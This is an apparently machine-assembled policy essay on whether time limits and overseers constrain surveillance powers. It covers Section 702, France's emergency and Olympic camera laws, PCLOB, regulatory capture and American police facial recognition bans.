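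By the time the three powers lapsed, officials had less need of them. The NSA had already shut down the phone records programme that replaced bulk collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the programme had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation. The government had never used the provision on suspects without known links to a foreign power. Investigators could also keep using all three powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the president could do the same things without Congress. The lapse therefore shows that temporary powers can end, but it is weak evidence that useful ones do.

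### France moves its emergency into ordinary law

French law lets the government declare a state of emergency for twelve days, and only parliament can extend it. President François Hollande declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by six months. Parliament extended it six times in all, and it ended on 1 November 2017.

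During France's two-year state of emergency, local officials could order house searches without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. The government also confined 24 climate activists during the 2015 Paris climate summit, although the emergency had been declared in response to terrorism.

The emergency ended on time, but two days earlier a new law had put versions of its main powers into the ordinary code. A judge now had to approve searches in advance. The minister could confine a suspect only to prevent terrorism, and only to an area at least the size of a town rather than to a house. Police used the new search power far less often than the old one. This fits Goldsmith's pattern, in which a power survives in a narrower form with a judge involved. It also fits Gross's account, since a response to one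 night's attacks had become part of everyday law.

The new law's main powers were themselves due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 2021, then passed a law that month making them permanent. That law also made permanent an "experiment" from 2015 that let the intelligence services run algorithms over communications records to look for signs of terrorism. Parliament had already extended the experiment twice. In both cases, the temporary period mainly gave officials time to show that they could use the powers without a public outcry.

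### Cameras for the Olympics

A French law of May 2023, passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, authorised software that analyses live camera footage and alerts staff to any of eight things listed by the government, including abandoned objects, fires, weapons and dangerously dense crowds. The law allowed the software at sporting, cultural and recreational events until 31 March 2025, well after the Games. It barred the software from using face recognition or other biometric identification.

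An independent committee was to evaluate the trial, but officials didn't wait for its findings. The Paris police chief called for an extension in September 2024, and the prime minister, Michel Barnier, soon told parliament that the government wanted to use the method more widely. The committee reported in January 2025 that the software did fairly well at spotting people in forbidden areas, but often raised false alarms about abandoned objects and struggled to detect fires and people who had fallen.

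Parliament then amended a transport security bill to extend the trial into 2027. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The trial had expired some weeks earlier. The government proposed extending it again in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with a new end date of December 2027, and the Senate passed the bill that June.

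The trial has some features of a well-built limit, including a fixed list of uses, a ban on identifying people and an outside evaluation. The ban on biometrics survived the first attempts to extend the trial. The end date held up less well, and the only real obstacle to moving it was a rule about parliamentary procedure. Officials were not discouraged by the trial's modest results, perhaps because they expected the software to improve, as it probably has since 2024.

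### What each renewal of Section 702 obtained

Section 702 lets agencies target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect any messages those foreigners exchange with Americans. FBI agents can then search the data for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Most of the debate in Congress has been about these searches.

In December 2012 Congress renewed the Section 702 surveillance power unchanged for five years. The next renewal, in January 2018, came after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures and added conditions. One required the FBI to submit written rules for its searches to the FISA court. Another required it to get the court's approval before reading the results of certain searches meant only to find evidence of crime.

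The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) recounts that, by September 2021, the FBI had never asked the court to approve a crime search, although the Justice Department had reported several cases in which it should have. The written rules worked better than the approval requirement. When the court first reviewed them in 2018, it found that the FBI was running so many unjustified searches that its practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

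The FBI was slow to improve. It began requiring agents to justify each search, but let them choose a reason from a drop-down menu. In 2020 and 2021, staff improperly searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Some violations were accidental, because the system searched Section 702 data unless the user remembered to exclude it. In 2021 the FBI reversed that default, made agents write out their reasons, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

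Congress renewed Section 702 again in April 2024, after missing the deadline by less than an hour. A proposal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data had just failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The new law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every such search and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of crime. It extended Section 702 for just two years, whereas earlier renewals had run for more than five (Marquis 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*).

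The renewal also expanded the power. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters count 56 reforms, but that the law widened the definition of the companies that must help with surveillance. The reported aim was to cover data centres, but critics feared that the definition could reach landlords and coffee shops, and a promised clarification never became law. The deadline that reformers use to demand conditions also gives the agencies a chance to ask for more power.

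### How far the searches fell

The official counts of FBI searches for Americans' data look like a triumph for the reforms:

| Year | Searches | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, highlights the 94% drop from 2022 to 2025. More than half of that drop came before the 2024 law passed. The inspector general found that several of the law's provisions wrote existing FBI policies into statute, which makes those policies harder to abandon but doesn't explain the earlier decline. The court's criticism and the Justice Department's audits probably deserve much of the credit. But the court was reviewing rules that Congress had required at the 2018 renewal, so the expiry date also had an indirect effect.

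The counts also leave out some searches. One FBI system had a filter that let agents find people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. The FBI had not been counting uses of this filter, but in about August 2024 Justice Department lawyers became concerned that they were searches and had to meet the same legal requirements. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of these searches would probably have met the rules anyway, but conceded that there are no data to check this. The Brennan Center for Justice objects that the reported improvement can't be relied on without audits.

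In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly found that the FBI, NSA and CIA were using a similar tool. This is reinterpretation, like the Calder city attorney's decision that a ranked list of faces does not count as recognising anyone. An agency that decides what counts as a search can quickly reduce its number of searches. AI will make it harder to say what counts, because a model that summarises a target's correspondence may describe an American's part in it without anyone typing the American's name.

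Still, the improvement seems real. The inspector general found that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier had apparently stopped, and that most remaining violations were clerical. Because the review covered only one year under the new law, the inspector general declined to say that the problem was over. The Volokh Conspiracy cites an oversight board staff report that put compliance with the newest rules at 98.5%.

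Some FBI witnesses now worry that agents search too little and could miss a threat. They may be right, but this complaint would also come before what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback.

### The lapse of June 2026

Two years after the 2024 renewal, Congress could not agree on another. In April 2026 the House rejected extensions of five years and of 18 months, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. The House then passed a three-year version by 235 votes to 191, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). The Senate would not take it up, and both houses settled for another 45 days, according to The Washington Times (2026).

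In return for the second delay, Senator Ron Wyden got the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to ask the administration to declassify the court's March opinion within 15 days, so that members could read it before they voted. The administration missed that deadline, POGO (2026) reported, and by 22 June it still seemed to have published nothing.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyal ally, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was due to take charge. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described the prospect as "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 to 198, with 19 Republicans against it and seven Democrats in favour, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority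 on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 lapsed at the end of the next day.

Officials credit the programme with contributing to over 60% of the president's daily briefing, Michigan Public (2026) reported, so this was not a power that they had stopped wanting. But the lapse took little away from them at first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that under transition rules dating from 2008 any order, authorisation or directive already in force continues until its own expiry date. Three things therefore survived:

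- The surveillance court had approved the programme for a year on 17 March 2026, so collection could go on until March 2027.
- The government's directives still obliged companies to hand over communications, and the court could still enforce them.
- Companies that complied with a directive kept their protection from lawsuits.

Himes said before the vote that no court had tested this arrangement. The surveillance court had, however, ruled on a similar one. Yahoo was still resisting its directive when the Protect America Act expired in 2008, and the court ruled that the directive still bound the company. Congress later strengthened the transition rules, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). A company would risk nothing by continuing to cooperate but would face large daily fines if it stopped.

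The main loss would come in March 2027, when the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, and the court approves a few hundred individual orders in a typical year.

On 6 June Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the agencies identify what intelligence they would lose, look for other ways to collect it and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance during the gap. Such an order would face few legal difficulties where agencies collect abroad under the president's existing powers. Inside the United States, the president would have to claim the power to override FISA, as the Bush administration did in 2001.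 If the president issued such an order and the courts accepted it, an expiry date would remove the rules attached to a power but leave much of the power in place.

By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed Section 702. Democrats had won both houses in November, and supporters of the programme in both parties tried to renew it before the new members arrived. The Republican senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Himes wanted to act quickly because a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA also wrote to Congress to ask for renewal (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). In a letter, 27 groups opposed any use of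 the defence bill to renew the programme (Demand Progress 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). Wyden, who has fought for a warrant requirement for years, said real reform had never felt so close (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

### When an expiry date has force

Expiry dates have led to new conditions on government powers more often than they have ended those powers, and even the conditions seem to require a scandal. Congress renewed Section 702 unchanged in 2012, when the public knew little about how the agencies used it. The renewals of 2015, 2018 and 2024 all followed damaging disclosures, from Snowden or from the surveillance court's published opinions. Legislators who learn how a power has been used can demand changes when it expires, because the government needs their votes to renew it, but the expiry date does not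 itself bring that information out.

The transition rules that kept Section 702 going both help and hurt reformers in this bargaining. Because a lapse doesn't immediately cut off the agencies' surveillance, members can vote no without fearing blame for an attack the next week, which helped reformers in June. But supporters of renewal also get nine months to win a more favourable vote, perhaps by attaching renewal to a defence bill. Reformers gain from the delay only if it pushes the decision past an election that favours them, as it may have done in 2026.

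If Calder's council wanted to try face recognition for a year, it could use a sunset clause. The police would buy the software, train staff and solve some robberies, and then the chief would ask for an extension with shopkeepers' support. France's experience suggests that the chief would ask before anyone had evaluated the trial. The clause would work better if the council required an outside evaluation before voting and let the evaluator, rather than the police, decide what counts as a search.

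## Whether overseers stay independent

An outside evaluator would improve Calder's trial of face recognition only while the evaluator stayed independent of the police. Pessimists expect overseers to start siding with the agencies they watch, a problem economists and political scientists have studied since the 1950s in regulators of railways, airlines and banks. American surveillance overseers do this less than critics usually allege. They more often fail because a president, a legislature or the agency they oversee leaves them without members, money or accurate information.

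### Why regulators might go soft

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulatory agency in the United States. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected its views to move closer to the railways' as it aged.

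The letter inspired the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes the life cycle of a regulatory agency. A long public campaign creates the agency. In its youth it is zealous, but the industry knows more and has better lawyers. Then the public loses interest while the industry keeps paying attention, and the agency begins to act more like the industry's manager than its policeman. In old age it protects the existing order, often until a scandal breaks.

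George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in a 1971 article that agencies may serve industry from the start, rather than drifting toward it, because industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. In one test, he looked at state weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned more of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from road competition. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

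*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later models of how industries influence regulators, including through jobs for former regulators, selective information and threats. Selective information probably matters most in surveillance, since nearly everything an overseer knows about a secret programme comes from the agency that runs it.

### A standard of proof

Stigler also wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", which implies that whoever gains from a rule presumably arranged it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation benefits somebody, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some. In 1992, for example, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they complied with it. He took this as a sign that they liked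 how the rule kept newcomers out. Inertia or public support for the rule would also explain why they stopped asking.

Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. an account of the public interest that critics could prove wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

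Very few allegations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that even their best candidate, the board that regulated American airlines until the 1980s, is open to doubt. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Reiss (2014) would not call close ties between regulators and industry "capture", because the word condemns them before anyone has weighed their benefits.

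Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, special interests make regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is far less common. The distinction matters for overseers too, because a weakly captured one is worth repairing, while a strongly captured one mainly gives the agency the cover that Olney described.

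The police have a motive to influence Calder's review board, and its chair is a former deputy chief, but neither fact proves capture. The case would be complete if the board had upheld five of every fifty complaints before the chair's appointment and none of fifty similar ones afterwards, and if emails showed that the department had pressed the mayor to make the appointment. The ordinance already sets out the public interest, the complaint figures would be evidence of a shift away from it, and the emails would be evidence that the department helped cause that shift.

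In 2007, for example, Wired reported that AT&T and Verizon executives had sharply increased their donations to Senator Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee as it prepared a bill granting phone companies immunity. Rockefeller's office denied any connection. The companies wanted immunity and got it, but the donations don't show that the companies caused the shift, because the committee had also read the government's letters to them and 69 senators voted for the final bill.

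The standard for proving capture is harder to apply to overseers of secret agencies than to airline regulators. An agency's aims overlap with the public's because preventing attacks is in the public interest. Overseers' decisions and their dealings with the agency may also be classified. Failing to prove capture is therefore weaker evidence of independence for these overseers than for a regulator that works in public.

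### A court that hears one side

The court that FISA created has eleven judges, whom the chief justice picks from the ordinary federal courts for seven-year terms. It normally hears only the government. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected about a dozen of some 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

A judge's approval rate is weak evidence about independence unless we know what the government chose to submit. Suppose government lawyers consider 1,000 wiretap applications and know that the judge is strict. They drop 300 and submit the 700 strongest, and the judge approves 699. A lenient judge might receive all 1,000 and approve 999. Both judges approve about 99.9%, although the strict judge has prevented 300 wiretaps. Judges in ordinary criminal cases also approve nearly every wiretap request, and few people think those judges are under the government's control.

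The rate also left out changes that the court demanded before approving an application. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4% of matters over three months had involved substantive changes after the court's questions or action. The federal courts later published fuller counts. In 2018 the judges refused 30 of 1,318 applications outright, refused 42 in part and modified 261, about a quarter in total. These counts don't show how much each change mattered.

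The court's record on the largest programmes is mixed. In 2006 one of its judges approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the court published no full legal explanation until September 2013, after Edward Snowden exposed the programme. But in 2009 Walton found that the NSA had for years broken the court's rules on searching those records, and for some months he made the agency seek approval for its searches. In 2011 another judge, John Bates, complained that, for the third time in less than three years, the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. This is better evidence that the agency misled the court than that the judges had lost their independence.

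Mistakes of this kind are harder to catch when the court hears only one side. The court approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications.

In 2015 Congress told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to appoint an outside lawyer in cases that raise a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. Outside lawyers argued against the government's position in the 2018 review in which the court found that the FBI's searches of Section 702 data broke the law. They help most when the law is in dispute. Applications to monitor one person usually depend on facts, and an outside lawyer would need access to the FBI's files to find out what the agents had left out.

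The way judges are selected is a separate weakness. In 2013 The New York Times reported that Chief Justice John Roberts had chosen all eleven judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and that Republican presidents had appointed ten of them to the federal bench. One person's choices can tilt a court without any action by an intelligence agency, so the imbalance would not count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, although it could have the same effect.

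### Committees with little to gain

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied the congressional intelligence committees in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) and blamed their weakness mainly on members' incentives. Few voters choose a representative for supervising the CIA closely. A member who stops a wasteful secret programme usually can't tell anyone, while a member of the agriculture committee can take credit at home for a farm payment. Secrecy also deprives the intelligence committees of the outside groups that help other committees by complaining when something goes wrong.

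Congress made this worse with its own rules. Term limits on the intelligence committees removed many members just as they had learned the subject, though the Senate has since dropped its limit. Other committees control most of the money, so an agency that disliked the intelligence committees' demands could look for friendlier members elsewhere. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional." Congress adopted many of the commission's recommendations for the executive branch but few of its recommendations for Congress.

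None of this requires an agency to influence anybody, so it is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition. The committees can also stand up to the agencies. While Senate staff were investigating the CIA's interrogations, CIA officers searched computer files that the staff were using, and the agency's director apologised in 2014. The committee still published its damning summary that December. But the interrogations were already a scandal, and a senior senator, Dianne Feinstein, was willing to spend years on the investigation. Zegart's argument suggests that a committee will rarely make the same effort over searches of purchased data that have caused no scandal.

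### A board that lost its members

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in the president's own office in 2004, in the early years of the war on terrorism. The 9/11 Commission had recommended a board inside the executive branch, reasoning that a shift of power to the government called for stronger checks (U.S. District Court, 2025). In 2007 the board's only Democrat, Lanny Davis, resigned after the White House edited a board report. Congress then rebuilt it as an independent agency with five members serving six-year terms, no more than three of them from one party.

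Once it had members, the board was willing to contradict the agencies. In 2014 a majority found that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had no sound legal basis. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who could question engineers directly, later joined the board. In 2024 it held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism.

The board needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, one seat was already empty and the chair's term was about to end. President Trump fired Felten and Travis LeBlanc, the other two Democrats, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. The board could no longer open or close projects, though staff could continue approved work, according to The Record.

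Felten and LeBlanc sued, and their case went to Reggie Walton, a former member of the surveillance court. In May 2025 Walton held the firings unlawful, reasoning that Congress had meant to protect members even though the statute does not say so expressly. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the government's appeal. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports that the Justice Department argued the statute gives members no clear protection from removal. The appeals court then put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

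The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, that Congress cannot stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the majority objected to protecting officials who exercise executive power, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in the government's name. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board only reviews programmes and gives advice, so its fired members can argue that *Slaughter* doesn't apply to them. They must still show that Congress protected them from removal in the first place. Their appeal seems to have been undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court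 to rule for them.

In April 2026, weeks before Congress had to decide on renewing Section 702, PCLOB's staff published a report that largely praised the programme. The full board had adopted its policy for working without a quorum in October 2024, in *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024). According to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*, the staff could publish because the board had opened its Section 702 project while it still had a quorum. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called the report the work of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns" (quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). In the Volokh Conspiracy's view, the report made a strong case for renewal.

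Williams had taken a similar position in 2023, which counts against the critics' understandable suspicion of capture. That year three members recommended requiring court approval for the FBI to access the results of its searches for Americans, and Williams was one of two who disagreed. By 2026 that majority was gone, so Congress received only one side of the argument, whereas the 2023 report had included both. The staff still criticise the FBI. A later report faulted its method for ranking domestic terrorism threats for a lack of rigour, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, although that complaint is more about efficiency than privacy.

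Capture and disabling need different remedies, and outsiders can see some failures much more easily than others:

| How an overseer fails | Example | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Calder's review board, if the police arranged the choice of its chair and its findings then changed | Whoever appoints members, once somebody proves the influence |
| Dismissal | PCLOB in January 2025 | Courts, or a president and Senate who fill the seats |
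| Vacancy | PCLOB from January 2017 to October 2018 | The president and Senate |
| Defunding | The inspectors general's joint council, whose money the White House budget office withheld in October 2025 | The budget office, or Congress and the courts |

Vacancies can stop an oversight board from working, even without a scandal. According to Lawfare, PCLOB had no quorum for 20 months after January 2017 and again from mid-2021 to February 2022. In 2024, the Senate did not act on President Biden's nominee for an empty Republican seat. Staff cuts can have the same effect. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, a large user of face recognition, dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office.

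The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with more quorum rules, which give the Senate some control over regulators because an agency without a quorum can't impose new rules. But quorum rules make a watchdog easier to silence, because the president can stop its board from publishing findings by firing enough members to break the quorum. Congress could let any single member open an inquiry and publish a report, or put the watchdog in the legislative branch, where the president's power to fire is much weaker.

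PCLOB does not fit the pessimists' prediction of drift well, since it was still criticising the agencies when Trump emptied it. It is also a problem for the design view, because having members from both parties and access to secret records did not help the board once a president was willing to fire them. Goldsmith's hope that several overseers will make up for one another's failures also looks weaker when the same president can dismiss both inspectors general and board members.

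### Suppliers that can push either way

When an agency uses AI, the company that supplies it has an interest in how strict the overseers are. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), is the best-known study of the industry's influence on policy. It draws on interviews with 17 policy experts, of whom 15 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research as ways companies influence policy. The experts mainly feared weak or missing regulation, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. The interviews record what experts believe, so they cannot show that a company changed a particular rule.

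In 2023 TIME obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and that some of its proposed changes appeared in the text Parliament later approved. The documents are good evidence that OpenAI wanted to influence the law and that the text moved toward its position. It is harder to tell whether this harmed the public, because other companies and some governments also wanted the change, for reasons they could defend.

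The industry also loses some political fights, as it did in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on most state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported the freeze. Members of the industry also disagree with one another. Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, opposes strict state rules. It received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

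People who want less regulation use the word "capture" too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this theory, which resembles Stigler's, a large company wants costly safety rules that keep smaller rivals out. Anthropic had just supported a California law on the safety of advanced models, but the law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so it seems poorly suited to blocking newcomers. Other rules might block them more effectively, so the accusation should be judged separately for each rule.

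Suppliers also gain influence, less visibly, when governments depend on them. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, and Google offered its own for less than 50 cents. Such trials are good value if agencies can still leave. In 2024 ProPublica described how Microsoft had given agencies free security upgrades that became expensive to replace once the trial ended. An agency that depends on a supplier has a reason to resist any limit that would interrupt the service, and an overseer without engineers may have to ask the supplier how the system works.

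A supplier can also press for stricter limits on the state, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, but this is harder than getting a system into use, which takes persuading only one customer. Unless the supplier's competitors accept the same limits, the customer will go to them. In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using its face recognition software for a year. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments and would not until a national law governed it. Departments that wanted face recognition could still buy it from Clearview AI, which had built its gallery from billions of photographs on the internet.

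## Police facial recognition bans in American cities and states

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and about twenty cities and counties followed within two years. Many acted in the months after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Studies had found that the software made more mistakes with Black faces, and the first known false arrest based on it, of a Black man in Detroit, had just become news. The software then improved and homicides rose, which makes these bans the closest thing in American law to a direct test of whether a limit on AI survives once officials want the tool.

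### How many bans still stand

By March 2023, Vermont and 21 local governments elsewhere had passed a ban at some point, according to Governing, citing the campaign group Fight for the Future. MacMillan (2024), in the Washington Post, reported the same total for May 2024, citing the Security Industry Association, whose members sell the technology. Both tallies count votes to ban, so they could include small towns that later dropped their bans. New Orleans is the only clear reversal among these governments.

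| Limit | Passed | Later change | Position at the latest date known |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 cities and counties | 2019–2021 | No known repeal | Ban on the books (May 2024) |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | Council allowed searches in July 2022 | Searches allowed, live alerts not (April 2026) |
| Vermont | 2020 | Exception for child sex crimes in 2021 | Serious crimes only (end of 2024) |
| Virginia | 2021 | Legislature allowed police use from July 2022 | Allowed with conditions (end of 2024) |
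| California, body cameras only | 2019 | Expired in January 2023 | No replacement (January 2025) |

Cities passed roughly 18 bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but none in 2022 or the first half of 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Its total is slightly higher than other counts.

States kept passing facial recognition laws, but they mostly set conditions on police use instead of banning it. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts 15 states with limits on police use at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first to require a warrant. Maryland allows searches only for a list of serious crimes and requires prosecutors to disclose the searches to defendants. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial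 Recognition Technology* (2025, updated December) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws on the technology, including places that only set conditions. The trend fits Goldsmith's account, since police get the power in a narrower and lawful form.

### Virginia and California

Virginia's ban lasted about a year. The legislature passed it in 2021 through a process that gave software companies little say, but their lobbyists were prepared in 2022, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2022). From that July, police could use any product that had scored at least 98%, with little variation between demographic groups, in one accuracy test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. The new law barred real-time surveillance, made misuse a crime, and prohibited police from using a match as probable cause for a warrant.

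Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate who had led the push for the ban, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans in other states. They had a commercial reason to want one. Clearview AI had just settled a privacy lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its main product to private American companies, which left it more dependent on the police. Virginia comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than most cases called capture, because the companies lobbied for a specific change and got it. But the senator who described their lobbying thought the new law struck a better balance between liberty and police work, and the law is stricter than having none.

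The 98% figure applies only when the wanted person's photograph is in the gallery, so police searches can go wrong more often than it suggests. Suppose police run 100 searches, and the photograph is in the gallery for 60 of them. The software will find the right person in about 59 of those. In the other 40 searches, a system that always returns the closest faces will still produce lists of strangers, and a detective has to notice that none of them is the suspect. Washington State requires agencies to test the software in working conditions before they use it, which should catch more of these problems than laboratory testing would.

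A 2019 California law barred police from using face recognition on body cameras and other mobile devices, but it expired on 1 January 2023, a date state senators had added to the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tried to make the ban permanent, but police opposed the effort at a time when the news was full of smash-and-grab robberies. In 2023 Phil Ting, an assemblyman who had worked with the ACLU on the original ban, proposed a bill to permit police use. The ACLU backed a rival bill that would have banned the technology on body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. Neither bill became law. California has no statewide rule specific to body cameras, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*.

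### New Orleans changes its mind

The New Orleans council banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that the police were using it despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). By May 2022, the city had recorded 67% more homicides over two years than in the two years before. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the council to repeal the ban, while ten national civil liberties groups asked the council to strengthen it.

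On 21 July 2022 the New Orleans council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition in investigations, according to SDM's *New Orleans approves facial recognition after banning the software in 2020*. The council had planned to require a judge's approval for each search, but the criminal court judges said they wanted to know more about the technology before taking on that job. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council then passed rules for the searches without the requirement, two weeks after the July vote. This resembles the safeguard rollbacks that Naarttijärvi describes, except that the council dropped this safeguard before anyone had tried it.

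### Live alerts from a private network

The 2022 rules let police search with still images, but that same year a private network in New Orleans began using face recognition on live video. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) describes the network, Project NOLA, a non-profit that former New Orleans police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on bars, churches, homes and other private property, and runs live face recognition on about 200 of them. The software compares passers-by with "hot lists" of roughly 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde picked others himself because they appeared to be involved in serious crime. On a busy day the cameras produce hundreds of matches.

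City police received these alerts for about two years without the public knowing, and the system played a part in dozens of arrests. Lagarde says he was always open about it. The current superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might violate the 2022 ordinance. The Washington Post exposed the arrangement in May. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, the pause began in the district that includes the French Quarter and expanded to the whole city a few weeks later.

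On 16 May ten men escaped from the city's jail. The Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*, which argues for Project NOLA's camera network, reports that the cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter minutes after the alert went out and that police soon caught both. Kirkpatrick, the police chief, called the escape "the exact reason why facial recognition technology is so critical", and it is a strong example for a chief whose city limits the technology.

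Council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green had proposed an ordinance to legalise live alerts. The council postponed it several times, and Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August 2025. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) quotes his campaign, which said the plan needed "further study on impacts" and cited a new state law on immigration enforcement. Kirkpatrick also wanted the city to build its own live system, but that stalled too because opponents feared state or federal agents would take it over.

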